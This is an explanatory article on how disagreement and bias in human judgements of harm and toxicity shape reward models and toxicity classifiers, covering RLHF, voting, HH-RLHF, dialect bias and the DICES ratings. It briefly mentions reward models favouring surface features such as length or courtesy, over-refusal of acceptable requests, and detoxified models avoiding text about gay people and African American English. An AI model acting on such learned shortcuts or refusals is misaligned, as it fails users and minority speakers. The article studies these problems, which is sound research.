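# Ambiguous human judgements of safety and toxicity, and what they do to reward models

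## How human judgements of harm become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its responses. Raters say which of two responses they prefer, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score any response. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Developers use RLHF for safety as well as quality. They ask raters which response is more harmful or toxic, and these judgements help determine what the finished model will refuse, soften or say directly.

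People who understand a request can still disagree about whether it is harmful, and in some cases more than one verdict is defensible. For example, a user might ask a chatbot which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), people scored this prompt among others for harmfulness, and it was one of the prompts they disagreed about most. A public-health researcher would see a literature-review question with a published answer, and would call a refusal over-refusal, which means declining an acceptable request. The parent of a teenager in crisis might read the same answer as a list of means, and prefer a response that names nothing and asks whether the person is safe. A clinician could support either response, because the information helps families decide what to lock away but is the wrong thing to give somebody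 in distress who has given no reason for asking.

### Why raters differ

Raters disagree partly because they lack context. The request doesn't show who is asking or why, and a single fact about the user might bring the researcher and the parent to the same verdict. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe having raters mark outputs as "potentially harmful", then dropping the label because it required too much speculation about how the text would be used. A toxic paragraph does harm when a chatbot shows it to a user, but it may be useful to an engineer who needs examples for training a toxicity detector.

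A vague standard produces disagreement even when raters have the full context. "Harmful" could refer to the words themselves, to their likely effect on this reader, or to their effect on the most vulnerable reader who might see them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater may be consistent, so asking them the same question twice would not reveal that their definitions differ. Raters who agree on the facts and the definition can still disagree over values, such as how to weigh open access to information against a small chance of grave harm.

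Labels also vary because of instability, where the same rater's judgement changes over time. Someone who had no opinion about the self-harm question before seeing it will form one from whatever comes to mind, and may form a different one next week. Other labels are plain mistakes, such as a misclick or an instruction read too fast. Mistakes seem to explain the smaller part of disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

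Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. More context in the prompt helps with some disagreements, a better definition helps with others, and proofreading catches mistakes, but instructions will not make the parent and the researcher value the same things. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that a developer who finds real differences in values might reasonably personalise the model, whereas one who finds different readings of "helpful" should rewrite the question. However, developers cannot tell from a stored label alone which cause produced it.

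### From a choice to a score

The InstructGPT project set the pattern that much later work followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. Engineers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000. A ranking of four responses contains six preference pairs (two responses to the same prompt, with the rater's preferred one marked), and a ranking of nine contains 36. The engineers used these pairs to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

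The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If *r*A and *r*B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change the result. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If 99% prefer A, it is ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. The gap can therefore in principle distinguish a contested comparison from an obvious one.

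Whether the scores reflect disagreement among annotators depends on which labels the dataset keeps. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable, by minimising a penalty of −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response) for each pair. Suppose a hundred people judge one pair of responses, A and B, and sixty choose A. If the dataset keeps all hundred labels, the sixty push the gap between A's score and B's up, the forty push it down, and they balance at a gap of about 0.41. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, no label for this pair pushes the gap down. The penalty is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 and 0.01 at a gap of 4.6, and it keeps shrinking as the gap widens. The 60/40 pair is then indistinguishable from a unanimous one, and only the influence of other pairs, or the end of training, stops the gap from growing.

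The formula also leaves out the reasons for a choice. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, note that a rater may weigh correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the training data records only which response the rater preferred. A reward model fitted to such data may learn to favour a surface feature that happens to correlate with being preferred, such as length or a courteous tone.

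The last stage of training can turn a small gap in reward into a near-certain choice. The usual objective is the reward model's score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the language model's earlier behaviour. The behaviour that maximises this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the response's score. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, start out equally likely, and have the gap of 0.41. If β is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time. (Both values of β are illustrative, and real training may not reach the optimum.) Siding with the 60% is a reasonable policy, since a chatbot has to give some answer, but it means that the language model may rarely give the response the other 40% preferred, even if the reward model records the disagreement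 perfectly.

### What a vote does

Many labelling projects collect several verdicts on each item and keep the majority label. With few raters, the result depends a good deal on chance. Suppose 40% of people would call a certain response unsafe, and a developer picks three raters at random. All three say "unsafe" with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288. The majority label is therefore "unsafe" 35% of the time, although most people would call the response safe. Five raters reduce this only to 32%, and getting it near 2% takes about a hundred. A unanimous panel isn't much reassurance either, since three random raters will all agree on this item 28% of the time.

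Preference data for large models often has only one label per comparison, so there is no vote. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, because of cost. For any one item, a single label is less reliable than a vote, since a lone rater sides with the minority 40% of the time when people divide 60/40. Over many similar items, single labels are better because they preserve that division. If a thousand comparable pairs all divide people 60/40 and each has one label, about 600 labels go one way and 400 the other, and the reward model can still settle near the correct gap of 0.41. Voting exaggerates the consensus. A majority of three on each pair turns the division into 65/35 and the gap into 0.61, and a majority of five raises the gap to 0.77.

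This defence of single labels holds only if the pairs are comparable and the raters resemble the people whose opinion matters. It also leaves open what the average means when raters disagree because of their values and not because of noise. That question leads to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the other options. Ghafouri and colleagues say that for averaging to work as intended, a developer must assume that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers recovers a true signal. They accept that many comparisons, in which one response is clearly better, plausibly meet these conditions, but judgements of harm meet them less often.

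### The helpful and harmless comparisons

Much research on reward models uses HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), a dataset that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. Raters held live conversations with a language model, and at each turn saw two responses and picked one to continue with. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to make it produce something unacceptable, and picked the *more harmful* response. People who later train reward models for harmlessness on this data therefore treat the response the rater did not pick as the preferred one.

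| Stage of collection | Source of the responses | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with an early reward model choosing among its samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, which Anthropic replaced about once a week | 22,000 | none |

Helpfulness pairs outnumber harmlessness pairs by more than two to one, and about 95% of the harmlessness pairs come from the project's least trained model. The raters were also trying to provoke the model, so requests with an unclear purpose, like the one about the literature on self-harm, are probably less common in this data than in ordinary use.

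Bai and colleagues did not try to define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let raters interpret both words themselves. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. They chose raters for the quality of their writing, on the theory that good writers would judge well, and did not filter them by agreement. When Anthropic did its vetting, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

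The interface let raters say how strongly they preferred a response, but Anthropic discarded every comparison at the weakest setting and stored the rest as wins and losses of equal weight. The data therefore lack the closest calls, where ambiguity would show most, and don't distinguish mild preferences from strong ones. They also don't record whether either response was safe, so the less dangerous of two dangerous responses to a red-teaming prompt is stored as a win, and one response is stored as a loss even when both are fine.

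The two halves of the dataset can favour opposite responses. Suppose one response to the self-harm question gives a full answer and the other declines. A rater on the helpfulness task would probably choose the full answer. On the red-teaming task, the same rater might choose it again as the more harmful response, which would mark it as the worse of the two. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on the mixture could handle both, and larger ones did so better. The rater's task is an example of hidden context, meaning something that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Similarly, for InstructGPT, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness when it gathered training data but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a rater could in good faith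 reverse a verdict between the two stages.

Even so, models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were significantly more harmless than models trained on helpfulness alone, a result restated in *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper. Noisy labels can greatly change a model's average behaviour even when they are unreliable guides to particular borderline cases.

### Measuring agreement

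The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with their raters' on about 320 examples and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor relative to similar projects. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the InstructGPT training data and 77.3% among a separate group who produced none of it. The second group had not gone through OpenAI's screening test, so screening alone is unlikely to explain the agreement.

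Two people tossing coins over a preference pair would agree half the time, which makes 63% less impressive than it sounds. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is 50%, Anthropic's 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, and OpenAI's 72.6% to 0.45.

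Neither figure measures agreement about harm alone. Anthropic's sample came from a test set that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, and its researchers suspected that the sample was unlucky, since their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. OpenAI's raters were mostly judging everyday requests to write or brainstorm something. Sexual, violent and abusive content turned up too rarely in that data for the project to find significant differences between models. Agreement on questions like the one about self-harm could be much lower than 73% with little effect on the average.

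An average agreement rate also doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across pairs. If we treat Anthropic's researchers and raters as one pool, agreement of 63% could mean that every pair divided people roughly 75 to 25, or that people were unanimous on 26% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. This affects whether it is worth paying for more labels, because extra raters would reveal the majority preference in the first case, while in the second most pairs have no majority preference to find.

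Disagreement among raters limits how accurate a reward model can appear. On a pair that divides people 60/40, even a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen rater only 60% of the time. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of raters whose labels they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, close to the rate at which those raters agreed with each other, and the choices of other raters with 69.6%. Low scores can also come from the model itself. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, and none reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they added four simple features to the input (the length of the response, whether it was a refusal, a toxicity score, and its similarity to the prompt), the best result rose to 0.84, so at least part of the shortfall came from the models.

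High agreement among labellers would not prove that their labels are right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, acknowledged that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two outputs were similar. It also warned against testing a model with the same pool of people who labelled its training data. A good result on such a test shows that the model has learned those people's judgements, but it does not show whether the judgements are useful.

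### Recording opinions or applying a rule

Whether low agreement among raters is a problem depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims. Descriptive labelling records raters' own opinions, which suits a sociologist studying attitudes to hate speech. Prescriptive labelling asks raters to set their opinions aside and apply someone else's rule, which suits a platform enforcing its content policy. In descriptive data, disagreement may be what the researcher set out to measure, and a majority vote discards that information. In prescriptive data, disagreement means that a rater has misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and someone should investigate which.

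To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to 60 raters, randomly split into three groups of 20. The first group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

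| Instruction | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raw agreement in the opinion group is close to OpenAI's 72.6%, but its kappa is less than half of OpenAI's because one label, hateful or not hateful, was much more common than the other. The group's two figures imply chance agreement of about 67%, which is the level expected when roughly four in five labels are the same. Comparing raw agreement across datasets therefore requires knowing the chance agreement in each.

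The control group's results matter most for reward models. Raters given only a short definition agreed no more than raters asked for their personal opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them, so raters with brief instructions seem to have fallen back on their own views. HH-RLHF gave its raters similarly brief instructions. It collected opinions, as a descriptive approach does, but engineers then used them to train a single standard into a model, which is a prescriptive purpose. Röttger and colleagues warn against this middle ground, where the data neither captures the range of opinion nor applies one rule consistently. InstructGPT was closer to the prescriptive approach. Its researchers wrote detailed instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that the resulting model reflects their own preferences as well as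 the raters'.

Guidelines greatly increased agreement in this experiment, but raters were only answering a yes-or-no question about 200 short posts. A rule for chatbot responses has to cover more situations, and where it has a gap, raters must use their own judgement again. Agreement also doesn't make the rule a good one, since raters can all apply a bad policy consistently. The prescriptive approach at least puts the policy in writing, so others can object to it.

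*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters in prescriptive projects do not normally record which guideline they used for each item. If a policy permits factual information but forbids anything that could facilitate self-harm, two careful raters may follow different clauses and reach opposite verdicts on the question about the academic literature. The finished dataset will show one "safe" and one "unsafe" label without explaining the difference. The paper found only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required raters to name the guideline behind each label.

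## Rating studies of toxic language, and the classifiers trained on them

Researchers were collecting ratings of abusive comments from news sites and social media years before preference pairs became a standard way to train chatbots. They used the ratings to train toxicity classifiers, which score a piece of text by how likely people are to find it toxic. One widely used example is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Toxicity classifiers resemble reward models because both learn from human judgements and return one number, and developers can use either to steer a language model. Some toxicity studies recorded who the raters were and what they could see. Chatbot developers seldom publish such details, and Xu, Santosh and Plank cite an analysis which found that developers almost stopped describing their raters' backgrounds after 2022.

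Many toxicity datasets define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition depends on how an audience reacts, so a list of words cannot determine which comments are toxic. The same slur can be an insult from a stranger and a sign of belonging among the people it targets. A writer may repeat a bigoted remark to object to it, or exaggerate it as a joke. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) therefore treats toxicity as a breach of norms that causes stress in a particular setting, which makes it a property of an exchange between people. The paper criticises many systems for still scoring text in isolation.

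### Dialect, beliefs and identity

African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects common among Black Americans, with words and spellings that outsiders sometimes mistake for obscenity. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) investigated whether raters' insensitivity to dialect was making hate-speech classifiers racially biased. They found that markers of AAE correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or if its author identified as African American. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found systematic racial bias in all five.

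Two collections of tweets may differ in what they say as well as in dialect, so a higher rate of flagged tweets in one doesn't prove bias on its own. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Sap and colleagues made raters explicitly aware that a tweet was in AAE. Those raters were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive, so some of the offensive labels came from missing information rather than a settled view of the tweet.

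For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts and then answer questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in AAE, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. The table gives correlations between those beliefs and each rater's average rating, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

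| Rater's beliefs | Rating anti-Black posts as racist | Rating AAE posts as racist | Rating swearing as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of racial inequality, or racial resentment | −0.57 | 0.09 | none found |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 | none found | none found |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Respect for tradition and authority | −0.24 | none found | 0.25 |

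Conservative raters were more lenient than liberal raters about the anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing, so a developer couldn't fix the labels by adjusting for each rater's overall strictness. The largest correlation, however, arises partly because the questionnaire and the posts overlap. The questionnaire measured resentment towards minorities, and some posts, such as one asking why there is no white history month, express that same attitude. People who share it would be unlikely to call those posts racist.

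Raters' race predicted their ratings much less than their beliefs did. Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups did not differ significantly on the AAE posts. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, again linked conservative politics to harsher ratings of AAE. If these results hold more widely, hiring Black raters would reduce harsh ratings of AAE less than one might expect, and telling every rater about the dialect might reduce them more.

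A much larger experiment supports the view that identity has a small effect on average. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American raters: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool who identified as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. The researchers had selected two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's. If LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, the control pool would call 9.6% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly on toxicity, though they did on identity attacks, threats and insults.

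Larger disagreements about particular comments cancelled out in these averages. Raters scored comments on a scale from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic). The control pool's mean rating differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on about 12% of comments, and from the LGBTQ pool's on almost the same share. Of these disputed comments, 71% mentioned one of the groups, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters, and no control raters, objected to a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour.

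Some of this is chance, because each pool's mean rests on only five people. If a comment divided a single population evenly between "toxic" (−1) and "not toxic" (1), the means of two panels of five drawn from that population would differ by a point or more 11% of the time. Most comments in the study were less divisive, so chance probably doesn't account for the whole 12%. But examples picked from the extremes exaggerate how far the groups differ.

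The differences carried over into models when Goyal and colleagues trained one classifier on each pool's ratings. The control classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.52 to a comment whose author supported "the LGBT cause" and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The LGBTQ classifier gave it 0.12. Which classifier performed best depended on the test set. On HateCheck, a test set for hate-speech detection, the LGBTQ classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.79 and the African American one 0.71. On a test set of ordinary news comments, the LGBTQ classifier scored 0.87 and the African American one 0.91. Goyal and colleagues point out that the raters who label a test set in effect decide which model counts as the best.

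Perspective's scores also seem to match some people's judgements better than others'. On anti-Black posts, *Annotators with Attitudes* found that the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high on the racial resentment scale, and 0.17 with those of people low on it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot.

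### Showing raters the conversation

A moderator who sees only the words "Keep the hell out" will probably read them as abuse. In an example from *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), they are a reply to someone who wanted the title of a film with "hell out" in its name. Context can also make a comment that looks harmless seem worse, as when "Great argument!" follows an insult and becomes sarcastic.

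To measure how often context changes a comment's label, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of raters. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the preceding comment and the title of the discussion. The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments (5.2%). Of these, nine were labelled toxic only by the group that saw the context, and four only by the group that didn't. Only three people per group rated each comment, so some borderline comments would have changed label even without the context. A larger comparison gives firmer evidence that context matters. Raters with context called 1.5% of 10,000 comments toxic, and raters without it called 0.6% of another 10,000 toxic.

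Xenos and colleagues appeared to find the opposite effect. They took 10,000 news comments that about ten people each had already rated without context, and had five new raters judge each one alongside the comment it replied to. The share of raters calling a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. But the difference in panel size could explain much of this pattern. Suppose 2% of people would call a given comment toxic with or without context. A panel of ten is more likely than a panel of five to include one of those people, so the recorded share would fall for about 17% of comments and rise for about 9% even if context changed nobody's opinion. The two studies are therefore weak evidence that context pushes judgements in opposite directions on Wikipedia and on news sites.

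When Xenos and colleagues reduced the ratings to a yes-or-no label, 94.7% of comments had the same label whether or not raters saw the preceding post. For a few comments, though, seeing that post made a great difference. One reply asked whether someone was revealing their "innate bigotry and racism". Of the raters who saw the reply alone, 70% called it toxic, but none did when they also saw the hostile remark about newcomers that had provoked it.

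Because such cases are rare, a classifier can get them wrong and still do well on a test. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving classifiers the preceding comment and found no evidence of improvement. Xenos and colleagues found that giving it to Perspective reduced errors only on comments whose ratings had shifted by at least 20 percentage points when raters saw it. They then trained a model to predict which comments depend on context. The 250 comments it selected included more context-sensitive ones than 250 chosen at random, which suggests that finding the comments raters need to see in context could take less work.

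Reward models normally see the prompt as well as the response, but they don't see the user's identity or purpose. Neither experiment tested how much knowing these would change a verdict.

### Toxicity scores as a target

Language models trained on web pages learn to produce abuse, and researchers have used toxicity classifiers to reduce it. The two studies that best document the side effects are from 2021, before RLHF-trained chatbots were widely used. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind tested three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed web pages with high Perspective scores from its training data, which left only 22% of the pages at the strictest threshold. They also had the model generate up to four continuations of a text and kept one that a second classifier scored as safe. Finally, they used a classifier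 to shift the model's internal state away from toxicity as it generated text.

The researchers generated 25 continuations of each prompt and counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The original model produced such a continuation for 44% of harmless prompts. Combining the strictest data filter with the output filter cut this to 1%. Human raters also found the treated models less toxic.

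As the treatment grew stronger, however, human raters disagreed more with the remaining high scores. After the strongest treatments, most continuations that Perspective marked as likely toxic were false alarms. Of the continuations that still scored above 0.5 after the strictest data filter, 30% contained the word "gay".

Suppose, for example, that a classifier flags 100 texts, of which 80 are abusive and 20 are harmless texts about gay people. A treatment that removes 76 abusive texts and no harmless ones leaves 24 flagged texts, 20 of them flagged by mistake. Any large further improvement in the score has to come from writing less about gay people.

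The strictest data filter also raised the model's overall loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to about the level of a model a third of the size. The increase was larger for text about actresses than for text about male actors, although the original model had predicted both equally well. It was also larger for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and for tweets in AAE than for tweets in White-Aligned English, the researchers' term for the varieties they associate with white speakers.

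Human and automatic judgements also differed on dialect. When the filtered model continued tweets, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of AAE tweets and 14% of white-aligned ones. Human raters, scoring toxicity from 0 to 1, gave the continuations an average of 0.02 for AAE tweets and 0.04 for white-aligned ones, a difference within the margin of error for 100 samples per group. The gap in Perspective's scores may therefore have come mostly from errors by Perspective.

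Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage in GPT-2 after detoxifying it with four methods that relied on labelled comments. They measured perplexity, the exponential of loss, which rises as predictions get worse. The method that nudges a model's internal state raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. To compare dialects, the researchers used pairs of tweets with equivalent content in AAE and white-aligned English, which rules out a difference in subject matter as the explanation.

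The strength of the steering made a large difference. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned text before treatment, and almost 400 times as high under the strongest setting of another method. Steering turned a modest bias in the classifier into a severe one in the language model, much as a small β can turn a small gap in reward into a near-certain choice. People who compared the models' writing also judged the treated models worse at staying on topic when the prompt was in AAE.

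Loss can also fail to reveal the damage done by an output filter. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts at least a fraction ε of what a model would write, it cannot raise the loss per word or word-piece by more than −ln(ε)/*n* on a text with *n* of them. For a text of 100 pieces and a filter that accepts only 1%, the limit is 4.6/100, or about 0.05. A filter could therefore suppress nearly everything a model would write about women and barely change the model's loss. So a small gap in loss between groups doesn't show that a model treats them alike, though a large gap is evidence of bias.

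A developer may want some avoidance. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity of its own, so it cannot safely use a reclaimed slur as a member of the group would. They accept that avoidance would be wrong for some applications, and writing dialogue for a novel seems an obvious one. Their argument also does not justify a model handling AAE badly when a user writes in it. Xu, Pathak and colleagues warn that this could push AAE speakers to change how they write.

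These figures are for small models that continued text and were not trained to follow instructions, so they are not estimates for current chatbots. Work on detoxification has moved to larger models. *UniDetox* (2025) generated detoxifying text from a version of GPT-2 and used it to reduce toxicity in three models with around seven billion parameters, including LLaMA2-7B. Such text might also carry a bias from one model to another, but that result alone doesn't show whether it does. The 2021 studies still suggest a mechanism for bias. When raters mark a dialect or a topic as toxic too often, a model that learns from their labels may avoid it, and stronger optimisation can make the avoidance worse.

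### What better labelling can remove

Many of these problems may come from poorly run labelling projects. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that good practice can separate noise (error that obscures what people think) from signal (real differences between them). They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and a pilot study to examine disagreements. When raters count how often a name appears in a document, for example, any disagreement is noise. Kraus and Kroll class identifying sexist language as truly subjective because raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and they want researchers to keep the resulting disagreement.

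Their own case study shows how much disagreement can remain. Eighty people, after training and an attention check, judged whether questions put to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa. The study had no comparison group working under worse conditions, so it doesn't measure how much noise the good practice removed. It also doesn't show that the remaining disagreement was all signal, since nobody answered the same question twice.

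Experiments on toxicity show that telling raters about a tweet's dialect, or showing them the comment a post replies to, can change judgments they made because they lacked information. Neither step would reconcile raters who disagree about how much harm hate speech does.

Removing disagreement can also leave a shared bias in place, such as a common misreading of AAE. Before training their classifiers, Xu, Pathak and colleagues discarded comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic, which removed many of the disputed cases. The resulting models still did worst on AAE and on mentions of minorities. The researchers didn't train models with those comments left in, so we don't know whether the filter reduced or increased the bias, only that it didn't eliminate it. Using expert raters doesn't guarantee an unbiased classifier either. Goyal and colleagues describe earlier work in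 which a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets by Black-aligned authors as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets by white-aligned authors.

Kraus and Kroll also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They cite a UCLA project that defined television violence so precisely that its raters agreed closely, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A developer who raises agreement with detailed guidelines, as Röttger and colleagues did, still has to check the labels against the opinions of people who have not read the guidelines.

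## Rating studies of chatbot safety

A chatbot's response can be polite and still be dangerous, misleading or partisan, so chatbot safety researchers ask raters about more than offensive language. Some also collect far more ratings per item than a training dataset normally has, because three or five ratings are too few to tell whether people split 60/40 or 90/10 on a conversation.

### The DICES conversations

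*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. Most of the team worked at Google. Each conversation had at most five turns. Raters judged only the chatbot's last response, but they could read the earlier turns.

The main part of the dataset has 350 conversations. The team recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups that combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. Every rater judged every conversation, so a difference between two groups can't arise from one group getting worse conversations. At the median pace of two minutes per conversation, judging all 350 takes nearly 12 hours. A second part has 990 conversations and 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the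 US. Each rater judged only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters and 36,400 verdicts. They removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women. More of the men may have been careless, but somebody who sincerely thinks every conversation is safe would also give them all the same label. In a follow-up by the same team, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) add that one reason to inspect a rater's answers by hand was that the rater disagreed unusually often with others. This check can catch people who click at random, but it can also remove sincere dissenters and make raters seem to agree more than they do.

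### One "yes" out of sixteen

Raters answered 16 safety questions about each of the 350 conversations. Eight questions covered content that could directly lead to serious harm, four covered unfair bias, one misinformation, one political controversy, and two company policy, including whether the chatbot had promoted a brand, product or celebrity. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater's overall verdict as unsafe if any answer was "yes", unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe only if all 16 answers were "no". Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

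"Unsafe" in DICES therefore covers more than "harmful". A chatbot that recommends a brand of running shoe could get the same overall rating as one that explains how to hurt somebody.

The rule also means that rare objections can produce many unsafe verdicts. Suppose a rater had a 2.5% chance of answering "yes" to each of the 16 questions, independently. The chance of at least one "yes" would be 1 − 0.975¹⁶, or 33%, which happens to match the DICES total. Real answers aren't independent, since a response that incites violence will probably attract several objections, so the actual rate per question must be higher than 2.5%. But the example shows how a third of verdicts can be unsafe when raters answer "yes" to only a small share of the questions. Raters of the 990 conversations answered 24 questions, and at the same 2.5% the total would rise to 46%, so the shares of unsafe verdicts in the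 two parts of DICES can't be compared directly.

Rating mistakes mostly increase the number of conversations labelled unsafe. If a rater wrongly clicks "yes" on 1% of questions, 15% of the conversations that the rater considers entirely safe will be labelled unsafe. The rater would have to miss every problem in an unsafe conversation to label it safe.

Two raters can also agree on "unsafe" for unrelated reasons, one because the chatbot showed bias and the other because it made a false claim. Aroyo and colleagues released the separate answers along with the totals, so other researchers can check for this or combine the answers by a different rule, which a developer who kept only the overall verdict could not do.

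### Experts and the crowd

Each of the 350 conversations also has a gold label, which an expert assigns and users of the data treat as correct. The experts were Google staff who write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. One of them labelled each conversation, and a pool of five then checked the label. The gold label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse.

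The experts were much stricter than the crowd. If both groups had been making random errors around a shared standard, their differences would probably have been more balanced. The team chose the 350 conversations so that about half were already labelled unsafe and half safe. If the gold labels split the same way, the crowd's majority vote was "safe" for about 60% of the conversations that the experts considered unsafe.

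The crowd can be this lenient even though the rule makes "unsafe" easy to reach, because the rule applies to each rater separately, before the vote. If 40% of raters find something wrong with a conversation, the majority label is still "safe", although about 40 people objected. A developer who treated a conversation as unsafe whenever a quarter of raters objected would get stricter labels from the same answers.

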